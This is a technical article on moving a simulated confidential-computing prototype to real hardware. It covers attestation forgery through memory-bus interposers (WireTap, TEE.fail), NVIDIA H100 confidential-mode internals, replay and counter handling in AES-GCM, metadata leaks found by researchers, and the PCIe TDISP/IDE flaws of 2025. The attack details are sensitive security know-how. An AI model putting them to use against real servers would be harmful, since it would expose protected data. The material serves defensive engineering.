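All of this assumes that only a genuine chip can use its signing key. In autumn 2025, researchers disproved that assumption for Intel's server processors with two attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory.

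The researchers disclosed WireTap on 30 September. It used equipment costing less than $1,000 and took under 45 minutes to extract a key from Intel SGX, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online article by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The researchers used a forged report to join a test network run by the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret that its members share. Intel says WireTap was specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms with DDR4 memory.

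TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the attack to newer processors with DDR5 memory. The Ritual employee puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. The poster *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs cheaply from second-hand parts and tested fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

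| System | What the researchers obtained | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key with which a processor certifies its attestation keys | Signed reports for software that was not running in a TEE |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptography library inside a CVM | Showed that AMD's newer protection against ciphertext attacks does not stop a physical attacker |
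| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | A genuine GPU report from another computer | Passed GPU attestation while running workloads with no TEE protection |

The Intel result is the most damaging to attestation. The key came from a machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status, so its patch level would not have warned a verifier. The AMD keys belonged to software inside the CVM. Their extraction shows that the CVM's memory was not secret from a physical adversary, but the keys would not let someone sign false AMD attestation reports.

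For NVIDIA's GPUs, Chuang and colleagues tested applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. With the stolen Intel key, they could forge the CPU's report, and they presented the other computer's GPU report as their own. They ran a notebook server and a chat interface for a language model this way. Binding the two reports with *H* would not stop this attack, because someone who can forge the CPU's report can put any hash in it.

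Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, and they expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Forgery doesn't always require physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's platforms, makes forgery possible without it, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes for the flaw.

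#### Checking where the machine is

One response is to check who has physical control of the machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. The Ritual employee gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the firmware for its CVMs. Someone could run that firmware on their own TDX server at home, and the attestation report would look the same as one from Google's data centre.

The simplest check is a list of approved processors. heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* reports that WhatsApp's attestation originally accepted any SEV-SNP processor, so an attacker could have used one compromised elsewhere to impersonate Meta's servers. Meta has since added controls on which processors its system trusts.

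A cloud provider could also sign a statement that it owns a particular processor. Intel has published a standard for this, Platform Ownership Endorsement, but the Ritual employee wrote that the tools for it had not shipped. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining the CVM's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component in the server. The design checks that both come from the same physical machine, which is meant to stop an attacker from relaying one of them from elsewhere.

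These measures help against a stranger who extracts a key from a server in a garage. They do much less for the company in the example, because its provider controls the building and is also the party the TEE is supposed to keep out. A statement signed by the provider can't show that its own staff haven't attached an interposer. The company can use attestation to avoid trusting the provider's hypervisor and administrators, but it still has to trust the provider's physical security.

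## Replacing simulated GPU isolation and encrypted transfers

A valid attestation report identifies the company's GPU and its firmware, but it doesn't restrict access to the GPU's memory. In the example prototype, an access check and an encrypted channel do that, and both are ordinary code that the machine's owner can change. A confidential GPU replaces them with circuits and signed firmware inside the chip.

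### From an `if` statement to a firewall

The simulated GPU keeps its memory in an array and checks each request roughly like this:

```
read(requester, address):
    if requester is the host and address is protected:
        return an error
    return memory[address]
```

In a test, the host requests the weights and gets an error, but a host adversary can bypass this check, as with any software model. The check also covers only requests from outside the simulated GPU. A program running on the simulated GPU could copy the weights into unprotected memory, where the host could read them without breaking any rule.

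An H100 in confidential mode controls traffic in both directions. It sets aside most of its memory as the compute protected region (CPR). A firewall on the PCI Express connection blocks the host from the CPR and from most of the GPU's control registers, and a firewall on NVLink blocks other GPUs from the CPR. The host can still send a forbidden request, but it can't modify the firewall that blocks it.

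Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU restricts outgoing data. Once a compute engine, which does the GPU's calculations, has accessed the CPR, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the CPR causes a fault. The copy engines, which have their own encryption hardware, move data across the boundary. They encrypt data leaving the CPR for unprotected memory, and they decrypt and check data coming in.

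The idea comes from copy protection for films. Earlier NVIDIA GPUs could hold decoded video in a protected region, and only the display hardware could output it. NVIDIA tried a version for computing on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. It could keep data secret but not code, and it could not protect the integrity of either.

### Secure boot of the security processors

Firmware sets up much of this protection, so the host must not be able to install its own firmware. NVIDIA added firmware encryption, firmware revocation and defences against fault injection in the two generations before Hopper. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust and a start-up process that measures the firmware as it loads.

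The H100 has three small security processors. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU and negotiates keys. The third, SEC2, decrypts data, checks signed commands and wipes memory. Gu and colleagues traced the GSP's start-up as follows:

1. The driver in the CVM places the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find it.
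2. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on the copy.
3. That first part runs, copies the rest of the firmware into GPU memory and checks it too.
4. The GSP starts running the firmware and agrees on keys with the driver.

The host can alter the firmware in unprotected memory, but the signature check should then fail. In step 2, the processor has to copy the firmware before checking it, because otherwise the host could swap it between the check and the copy.

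It is still uncertain which processor sets up confidential mode. According to an NVIDIA talk, it is the FSP, but NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

SEC2 can also reset the GPU, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the host can see it again.

### One transfer from the CVM to the GPU

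Suppose the CVM sends one block of weights to an H100. The encryption algorithm is AES-GCM, which produces a ciphertext and an authentication tag that the receiver uses to detect changes. It also needs an initialisation vector (IV), a number that must be different for every message under the same key. NVIDIA uses a counter for this. A transfer works as follows:

1. The driver in the CVM opens an SPDM session with the GSP. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each end sends a public value and combines the other's public value with a secret of its own. Both ends arrive at the same master secret. The host carries the messages but can't work out the secret from them.
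2. Both ends derive a set of session keys from the master secret.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts the block with a 256-bit key and the current counter value.
4. It writes the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer in shared memory.
5. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them by DMA and calculates the tag again, using its own copies of the key and counter. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails.
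6. If they match, the copy engine writes the decrypted block into the CPR.
7. Each end adds one to its counter.

An H100 session has 44 keys, whereas a prototype might use one for everything. The GSP and SEC2 have six each, and the other 32 belong to eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system kernel. Using separate keys for each direction stops the host from sending the CVM's own message back to it as if it came from the GPU.

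All the channels on one copy engine share its keys, but each channel has its own counters. An engineer who copies this arrangement has to keep the channels' counter ranges apart. AES-GCM combines the plaintext with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the IV, using the XOR operation (⊕). If two messages *P*₁ and *P*₂ share a key and an IV, their ciphertexts satisfy

*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂

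Anyone who knows one message can then recover the other, at least up to the length of the shorter one.

### A replay with counter values

Suppose both counters start at 41, and the host saves a copy of everything in the staging buffer.

| Contents of the staging buffer | CVM's counter | GPU's counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A, encrypted with 41 | 41, then 42 | 41, then 42 | The GPU accepts A |
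| Block B, encrypted with 42 | 42, then 43 | 42, then 43 | The GPU accepts B |
| The host's old copy of A, in place of block C | 43, then 44 | 43 | The tags differ and the transfer fails |

The old copy of A is a valid message with a valid tag, but the GPU checks it with 43 instead of 41. For a 96-bit IV *n*, AES-GCM calculates the tag as

*T* = *G*(*A*, *C*) ⊕ *E*(*n* ‖ 1)

Here, *C* is the ciphertext and *A* is any unencrypted data that the tag also covers. *G* is a fingerprint function that uses a secret value derived from the key. *E* encrypts one 128-bit block made of the IV and the number 1. A replay leaves *C* and *A* unchanged, so *G* is the same for both tags. The tags can match only if *E*(41 ‖ 1) = *E*(43 ‖ 1), which is impossible because AES with a given key never encrypts two different blocks to the same result. An exact replay under the same key therefore always fails if the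 GPU checks the full 128-bit tag.

This depends on the GPU keeping its own counter. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores the sender's IV. A prototype that reads the IV from the message would check the old copy of A with IV 41 and accept it. The counter also exposes missing messages, since the GPU will reject message 44 if it has not received message 43. The host can still stop a transfer by dropping a message, but that is denial of service.

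A simulator can easily introduce a related flaw if it keeps the session key in a file and resets its counters to zero on every restart. The first message from an earlier run will then pass the check in a later one. The two runs also use the same keys and IVs, so their ciphertexts reveal the XOR of their plaintexts. The engineer can test for this by restarting both ends and replaying a message from the previous run. On the H100, each new session has a new master secret, so the old message's tag would be wrong.

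#### When the counter runs out

Each end has to change keys before its counter runs out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically, but NVIDIA (2025) reports in release notes from the same month that the release did not support key replacement on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. In that mode, transfers fail once the IVs run out, and the customer has to restart the CVM to get new keys. The release notes are the better source here because they cover specific products and a specific driver.

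A full 96-bit counter would never run out in practice, because its roughly 7.9 × 10²⁸ values would last about 2.5 trillion years at a billion transfers per second. NVIDIA's warning therefore suggests that the counter uses only part of the IV. An engineer can start the simulated counter near its limit and check that the driver changes the key or stops, since reusing a value would expose data.

### The register scan

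Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and the Ohio State University tested how much of this an H100 does in practice. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a CVM. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and intercepted calls from NVIDIA's closed-source software to other libraries.

In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, which the host reaches through a 16 MB range of addresses. They wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole range four bytes at a time, making 4,194,304 reads. They ran it both with confidential mode off and with it on.

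| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 reads) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With confidential mode on, the number of register reads that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, a drop of about 99.7%. The 99.78% figure is not the share of registers the firewall hides, because most of the range returned errors even with confidential mode off.

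NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU. It has not published what most of the registers do, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether the 1,042 readable locations reveal anything sensitive. They ask NVIDIA to explain these locations. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write to.

### Six paths between the CVM and the GPU

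In the other experiments, Gu and colleagues examined how data crosses PCI Express and identified six paths, each with its own message format and protection. They found no plaintext weights or prompts, but several paths reveal what the GPU is doing or give the host some opportunity to interfere.

#### Commands to the GSP

The driver controls the GPU by exchanging commands and replies with the GSP through two queues in shared memory. Gu and colleagues recorded these commands and identified them with 1,588 codes from NVIDIA's development kit. They then read the queues from the hypervisor, as a host adversary could.

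The contents of the commands and replies were encrypted, but their headers were in plaintext. The headers contain sequence numbers, the number of parts in each message and pointers to the next entry in each queue. If a message has more than one part, the number of parts can identify the type of command with high accuracy.

The host first has to find the queues. A table in shared memory lists their addresses, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore look for a 4,096-byte page that starts with its own address. A 64 GB CVM like the one in the study has only about 17 million pages to check.

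The host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this could reorder, repeat or skip commands, though they describe the harm to integrity as partial. If this path uses counters as in the replay example, the tag check should catch a repeated command. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers as well.

#### Memory transfers through the GSP

The driver also uses the GSP to read and write small amounts of GPU memory. The data was encrypted, but Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one CVM.

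Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because sending the command took up most of it. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the command queue could therefore tell large transfers from small ones without decrypting anything. This is much less information than the exact size, but it could help an attacker work out what the GPU is doing. The researchers suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

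#### Reports of memory faults

When a GPU program accesses an invalid address, the GPU reports the fault to the driver. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused such faults. The GSP encrypted each report before putting it in shared memory, but the host could see a pointer that moved whenever a new report arrived. Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

#### Unified memory

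To move pages for unified memory in confidential mode, the driver first uses a channel to SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of protected channels. It then sends encrypted commands through those pairs.

The protected channels keep their queues in the CPR or encrypt them. The queue for the initial SEC2 channel is unprotected, so the host could redirect SEC2 to commands that the host supplies. However, SEC2 checks a signature on the commands and should reject any that the driver did not sign.

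#### Wiping memory

When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory. The host can read these commands but can't alter them without invalidating the signature. The completion signal that SEC2 sends back is unprotected, because SEC2 has hardware for decryption but not for encryption. The host could change this signal, perhaps causing the driver to treat a wipe as complete before it is.

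#### CUDA programs

CUDA is the NVIDIA software that applications use to run programs on the GPU. The CUDA transfer path carries the weights and prompts, so it matters most to the company, but it is also the path researchers know least about. The code that handles these transfers is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw it obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and call ordinary encryption functions. They describe their account of how it protects each type of data as "reasoned speculation".

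The earlier example's account of how weights are transferred is therefore partly inferred from NVIDIA's description and the keys that the researchers observed. NVIDIA designed the GPU to encrypt application data, and the available evidence fits this, but Gu and colleagues' experiments don't independently confirm it for every kind of data.

All these results come from one GPU model on one platform, with two versions of NVIDIA's driver. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, which may have changed the software since. NVIDIA had already changed the wiping path between driver versions, using dedicated keys in place of one that the driver had also used for other commands.

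### Why a model built from public documents would miss these leaks

Nertney and Mandakolathur write, "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted." An engineer who built a simulated GPU from this sentence would probably write one function that encrypts a whole message, including the headers. A test could then search the simulator's staging buffer and find no plaintext, but the same test on an H100 would find unencrypted headers.

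The simulator would also lack the weakness in the wiping path. Simulators usually give every component the same encryption library, so the simulated SEC2 could encrypt its reply, and the engineer would have no reason to limit it to decryption. The difference in transfer times wouldn't appear either. Following the public documents more closely would not have helped, because they leave out these details.

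An emulator that ran NVIDIA's real kernel driver against an imitation GSP could have exposed some of the leaks. The driver, whose source code NVIDIA publishes, writes the headers of the commands it sends. The emulator would put those headers in shared memory in plaintext, where a test could find them. Building an imitation GSP that responds well enough for the driver to start would be a much larger job than writing the example prototype.

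Now that Gu and colleagues have published their findings, the engineer can add them to the simulator. For example, the simulated host could falsely signal that a wipe has finished, and the test could check whether the CVM's code relies on that signal.

### Changes in Blackwell and Vera Rubin

#### Direct access to CVM memory

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP and IDE instead of a staging buffer. They describe this in one passage as an option with compatible hardware and software, and in another as something for "in the future". The release notes from the same month list only staging buffers for Blackwell. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's later driver 590 still supported only staging buffers on these GPUs. A company that buys a Blackwell GPU for TDISP and IDE therefore needs to check whether its driver supports them.

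#### NVLink encryption

The software for Blackwell's NVLink encryption also arrived later than the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs in one CVM, but the August 2025 release notes list support for only one.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight B200 GPUs working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. This is evidence that the feature is available, but it is not a security test, because the user does not describe capturing the traffic or trying to change it.

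#### A whole rack as one TEE

Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. NVIDIA says that the platform is in full production and that its confidential computing extends across a full rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them.

The rack's Vera CPUs are also made by NVIDIA, which lists confidential computing as available on Vera and unavailable on its predecessor, Grace. A fast direct connection between Vera and the Rubin GPUs lets applications treat their memories as one pool. A prototype built around PCI Express and staging buffers may therefore model this system poorly, even if it models an H100 server reasonably well.

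VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin rack "encrypts every bus" but cited no independent test, so the engineer should treat this as NVIDIA's claim. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so the engineer should not apply their results to Vera Rubin.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

Whether a GPU encrypts its main memory depends on the product. The H100 does not. Its memory chips are inside the GPU's package, where a device attached to the circuit board can't reach them. Gu and colleagues note that code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them.

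The claim that "Blackwell encrypts GPU memory" may not hold for every Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA's release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. Encryption is more useful there because the memory is outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could attach a probe more easily. The entry for the B200, NVIDIA's larger data-centre GPU, does not mention this encryption, which is consistent with the accounts by Yin and Wang and in *CloakLM*.

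NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin rack "protects" GPU memory, which could mean encryption, access control or both. VentureBeat's phrase about every bus may refer only to the connections between chips, so it doesn't settle the question. Until NVIDIA's documentation is more specific, a careful engineer would claim only access control.

| Product | Transfers between CPU and GPU | NVLink traffic | The GPU's own memory |
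|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | Encrypted through staging buffers, with independent tests of several paths | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Access control without encryption |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Encrypted through staging buffers, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA and one user | Access control, with no claim of encryption in the August 2025 release notes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted through staging buffers, according to NVIDIA | Not relevant to the supported mode, which allows one GPU per CVM | Encrypted traffic to external memory, according to NVIDIA |
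| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected across the rack, according to NVIDIA | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Protected, according to NVIDIA, by a method it does not specify |

Encrypting transfers doesn't protect data after it arrives. For example, it doesn't prevent Rowhammer attacks, in which repeated accesses to one row of memory flip bits in a nearby row.

### Moving the prototype's code to a confidential GPU

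The company can keep its application and most of its tests, but some GPU functions don't work in confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's release notes, these include registering existing CPU memory for direct use by the GPU (`cudaHostRegister`) and GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data directly between a GPU and a network card. A simulated GPU might allow both. The engineer can make the simulator return errors for the unsupported functions, so that code that relies on them fails early.

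The application must also tolerate the loss of a session. If the driver shuts down, it loses the session keys, and the GPU must reset before they can establish new ones. To avoid this, NVIDIA supplies a background program that keeps the driver loaded. In the simulator, the engineer can shut down the driver without warning and check that the application resends the weights only after a reset and a new attestation.

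The "GPU-Ready" setting, which lets the driver accept work, can also mislead because it doesn't show that anyone has verified the GPU. In full confidential mode, either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user can turn it on, and in debug mode it is on from the start. The application should rely on the attestation result instead.

### What the engineer can claim after each replacement

The claims in the table assume that the company has verified the GPU in full confidential mode, that the CVM is secure and that the attacker is a host adversary.

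| Simulated part | Hardware replacement | Claim then permitted |
|---|---|---|
| An `if` statement that guards a memory array | The CPR and the PCI Express firewall | NVIDIA designed the GPU to block the host from protected memory |
| A set of registers that the host can read | The H100's register firewall | In an independent test, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads still returned a value |
| GPU firmware that runs as an ordinary program | Secure boot of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | The GPU is designed to run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, which may still contain bugs |
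| A session key in a file | SPDM key exchange and derived keys | The host can carry the messages but can't derive the keys from them |
| A function that encrypts copied data | Copy engines with AES-GCM and counters | The GPU can detect altered or replayed data, but the host can still observe some metadata and timing |
| A function that clears the array on reset | A reset that deletes the keys and wipes memory | NVIDIA designed the GPU to remove one customer's data before the next customer uses it |
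| Unprotected copies between simulated GPUs | NVLink encryption on a supported Blackwell system | NVIDIA says that the hardware encrypts this traffic, which is not true of Hopper's eight-GPU mode |
| A plaintext array for GPU memory | Memory inside the package of an H100 or B200 | The GPU restricts access to its memory, with no claim that it encrypts the contents |

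## Replacing simulated protection of direct memory access

The example prototype moves data between the simulated CVM and the simulated GPU with function calls, so none of its devices reads memory independently. A real GPU, drive or network card sends its own read and write requests to the processor, and the system has to control which of them succeed. The company can either keep devices out of private memory and pass encrypted data through staging buffers, or let a trusted device read private memory directly.

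### Staging buffers and direct access

With a staging buffer, software in the CVM encrypts the data before the device can fetch it, as NVIDIA's GPU driver does. The company has to trust that software, the GPU's firmware and its decryption hardware, but not the IOMMU, the link or any switch on the way, because they carry only ciphertext. The device must be able to decrypt the data, which an ordinary drive can't do.

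Direct access lets the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the link. This avoids the software encryption that limited transfers to about 3 GB per second in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the TCB grows to include the TSM's device-handling code, the processor's root port, the IOMMU and the device's TDISP firmware.

A CVM already depends on the firmware or software that acts as the TSM to protect its memory, but direct access gives the TSM more to do. For example, Intel's TDX Module needs extensions to run SPDM and manage link encryption, according to *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026).

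Direct access also increases the damage a compromised device can do. A compromised GPU that receives data through a staging buffer can misuse only what the CVM sends it, while one with direct access may be able to read or alter any private memory that the IOMMU lets it reach. The company's GPU handles the weights and prompts in either case, so the additional risk is to the rest of the CVM, including the keys for users' encrypted connections.

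### How a device gains access to private memory

TDISP divides the work between the TSM on the host and a device security manager (DSM), which is firmware on the device. A device can have several interfaces that the host assigns to different CVMs, but the example assumes a GPU with one. The steps below follow the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5* (2025), a log of changes to the code that the chip makers' drivers share:

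1. The TSM opens an SPDM session with the DSM through the device's mailbox and authenticates the GPU.
2. The TSM uses this session to install IDE keys in the GPU, and installs matching keys in the root port. The two ends then encrypt their traffic.
3. The host asks the TSM to bind the GPU to the CVM. The TSM connects the GPU to the CVM's private IOMMU tables and gives it private address ranges for its registers. The GPU's configuration is now locked.
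4. The CVM requests the GPU's certificates, measurements and interface report, which lists the address ranges that the GPU uses. It checks them itself or sends them to a remote verifier.
5. If every check passes, the CVM accepts the GPU and asks the TSM to start it. The GPU can now read and write private memory.

In steps 4 and 5, a request from the CVM goes to the hypervisor, then through the host's Linux kernel to the TSM, and the answer returns the same way. The shared code treats these messages as opaque because the host kernel is outside the CVM's TCB. The host relays the messages, so it can delay or drop them. The CVM also needs a way to detect a false answer, such as the hash comparison in Kumar K.V's patches for Arm.

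On most processors, the keys can be installed only through the TSM. Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, notes that only one of the architectures has a published way for an operating system to install keys in the root port.

In the staging-buffer design, the driver in the CVM holds the session keys. With TDISP, the CVM never receives the IDE keys and depends on the TSM to confirm that the link is secure. The devsec sample can report a secure link without performing the first two steps, so it can't test this part of the design.

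### TDISP states and errors

A device interface is always in one of four TDISP states. The specification calls the first two in the table CONFIG_UNLOCKED and CONFIG_LOCKED.

| State | How the device gets there | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| UNLOCKED | It starts here, and returns when the host or CVM releases it | None, but it can work with shared memory and the host can configure it |
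| LOCKED | The TSM locks its configuration | None, while the CVM checks it |
| RUN | The CVM accepts it | It can access the private memory that the TSM's IOMMU tables allow |
| ERROR | Someone changes a locked setting, or the encrypted link fails | None until software releases and sets up the device again |

The lock prevents the host from changing the device after the CVM has checked it. Without the lock, the host could move the GPU's control registers after the CVM had approved their addresses in the interface report, and might then redirect the CVM's commands to a device it controls. According to the patch *Add Device Security (TVM Guest) operations support* (2025), the device must monitor its locked settings and enter the ERROR state if anyone modifies them.

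Harmless software may also put a device into this state. Every PCI device has a command register that turns its memory access on and off, and Linux can write to this register during routine set-up. AMD engineer Alexey Kardashevskiy's patches for trusted devices include one that avoids unnecessary writes to the register, probably for this reason (Kardashevskiy (2026), *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*).

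The host can deliberately cause an error by changing a locked setting, but this only denies service. The prototype's application should treat the error like a GPU reset and send no more weights until the device passes attestation again. An engineer can add the four states to the simulator and change a setting in each one. In LOCKED and RUN, the change should stop the device from reaching private memory.

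A device in RUN has not necessarily passed attestation. In Kardashevskiy's patches, an administrator locks the device with one command and accepts it with another. Certificate and measurement checks come in a later phase of the Linux work. The company's software should therefore issue the accept command only after its own verifier has approved the GPU.

### Why TDISP needs encryption, address checks and authentication

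An encrypted link doesn't limit which addresses a device can request. Suppose a genuine GPU has a firmware bug that makes it request a page belonging to another customer. The GPU encrypts the request with the correct key, so the request passes the root port's integrity check. The IOMMU can still block the request because its tables for that GPU don't include the page.

An IOMMU can't detect tampering on the wires. An adversary with an interposer could change an answer in transit as the GPU writes it to an address it is allowed to use. The IOMMU would allow the write because it checks the source and address but not the contents. IDE would detect the change because the adversary can't calculate a valid authentication tag without the key.

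Both mechanisms could also work correctly with a fake GPU, and the CVM would then send the weights securely to the provider's own device. Only the SPDM authentication in step 1 would reveal that the GPU is fake.

The host adversary controls the ordinary IOMMU tables, so direct access also needs tables that the host can't change. Xu's patches for Intel processors set up a trusted part of the IOMMU and reserve the highest bit of its domain numbers, and therefore half of the numbers, for the TDX Module. IOMMUs use these numbers to keep different sets of address translations apart. The hypervisor can still manage ordinary devices with the other half.

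### One forbidden read

Suppose `cvm1` keeps the weights at physical address 0x240000000, and the company has accepted only `gpu0`. The provider tries to read the weights with its own storage drive, `disk0`. A software model might check the read like this:

```
dma_read(device, address):
    owner = page_owner[address / 4096]
    if owner is not SHARED and device is not in accepted[owner]:
        return an error
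    return memory[address]
```

The page number is 0x240000, and its owner is `cvm1`. The list of accepted devices for `cvm1` contains only `gpu0`, so the function returns an error and the test passes.

The host adversary can defeat this check without touching the `memory` array. It can add `disk0` to the accepted list or change the page's owner to `SHARED`. It can also call the function with `gpu0` as the device, because the model has no way to verify who made the request.

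On a server with TDISP, the same attempt goes as follows:

1. The hypervisor changes the drive's IOMMU tables so that they point to the page of weights. It then tells the drive to read that page.
2. The drive sends a request containing its own identifier and the address. TDISP traffic also carries a "T" bit, which is 1 for trusted requests. The drive has no trusted interface, so its request is untrusted.
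3. The root port passes the request to the IOMMU. For an untrusted request, the IOMMU uses the hypervisor's tables, which allow the read.
4. The processor's own memory protection still applies, and the page belongs to `cvm1`. Depending on the processor, the drive receives an error, a fixed pattern or ciphertext, but not the plaintext weights.

The IOMMU permits the forbidden read in step 3 because the host adversary programmed it to. The memory protection in step 4, which the hypervisor doesn't control, stops the drive. A test copied from the simulator may need a different expected result, because a test that passes only if it receives an error would fail on a processor that returns ciphertext, even though the weights are safe.

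Other attempts on the same server stop at different points:

| Attempt | Software model | Hardware with TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| The drive pretends to be the GPU | Succeeds, because the caller supplies the device's name | The root port rejects it, because the drive has no key for the GPU's encrypted stream |
| The GPU reads the weights in LOCKED | Succeeds if the engineer left out the TDISP states and listed the GPU as accepted | The GPU can't send trusted requests yet, so memory protection withholds the weights |
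| The GPU reads the weights in RUN | Succeeds | Succeeds if the trusted IOMMU tables include the page |
| The GPU reads another CVM's page in RUN | Returns an error | The trusted IOMMU tables don't include the page |

The simulator and the hardware produce the same result in the last two rows, so the simulator is useful for testing the rules, such as which pages the GPU should be able to reach. The first row shows a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

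### The IDE flaws of December 2025

On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) and PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCI Express, disclosed three flaws that four Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. Because the flaws are in the specification, a chip that follows it can still be vulnerable. The table combines the descriptions in CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) and AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025).

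| Flaw | What the attacker exploits | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612) | The receiver doesn't detect some changes in the order of packets | It processes old data |
| Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) | A request times out, and a new request reuses its number while an old reply can still arrive | The receiver accepts the wrong reply, possibly in another security context |
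| Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) | The host reassigns a device without properly changing the keys or clearing old traffic | A write from the previous security context takes effect in the new one |

None of these attacks requires breaking the encryption. Reordering, for example, could cause harm when the GPU writes an answer to the CVM's memory and the CVM then reads a GPU register to check whether the work is finished. PCI Express rules require the write to arrive before the reply to that read, but an attacker could hold back the write and let the reply through. The reply indicates that the work is finished, so the CVM reads the memory and gets its old contents instead of the answer.

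A single counter for all packets would expose the missing write, as it did in the earlier replay example. But PCI Express has to let some types of packet overtake others, or traffic could deadlock. IDE therefore counts writes, read requests and replies separately. In this attack, the reply has the counter value that the receiver expects, even though it has overtaken the write.

#### How serious the flaws are

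The three flaws each score 3.0 out of 10 for severity under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 1.8 under version 4.0. The Hacker News (2025) attributes the low scores to the need for physical or low-level access to the IDE interface. Intel (2025) describes the attacker as privileged system software carrying out a highly complex attack.

The scores are a poor guide to risk on a confidential server. A flaw that requires high privileges gets a lower score because few attackers on an ordinary computer have them, but the host adversary has them from the start. PCI-SIG warned that the flaws could let an adversary breach the isolation between TEEs. The attacks' complexity is still a real obstacle, and neither Intel nor AMD describes an attack on a production server.

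Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores and two related families of network and edge chips as affected. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as not affected, but an unaffected GPU does not rule out a flaw in the root port of the processor it connects to. CERT/CC had no status for Arm, Google, Microsoft or Amazon when it published the notice.

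#### How the industry responded

PCI-SIG drafted a change called IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement. CERT/CC says that versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the PCI Express specification will include it, and that manufacturers can also apply it to existing PCI Express 5 systems. CERT/CC tells manufacturers to correct their IDE implementations and users to install firmware updates.

Intel published guidance for each flaw. For Delayed Posted Redirection, it also recommends updating to the first production release of TDX Connect, its technology for connecting trusted devices to CVMs. Intel expected that release with version 2.1 of the TDX Module. In its notice of 9 December, AMD lists no fix but says it will update the notice when PCI-SIG provides more details. A company buying either processor should ask for the firmware version that addresses all three flaws, since CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications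 may not detect them.

Simulating IDE as a perfect encrypted channel hides these flaws, because the channel delivers every packet once and in order. A more useful model can delay writes, replies and read requests independently. An engineer can then reassign the simulated GPU to another CVM while a write is still in transit, and check whether the software first changes the keys and clears the old traffic. This tests how the software handles reassignment but doesn't show whether a particular chip has these flaws.

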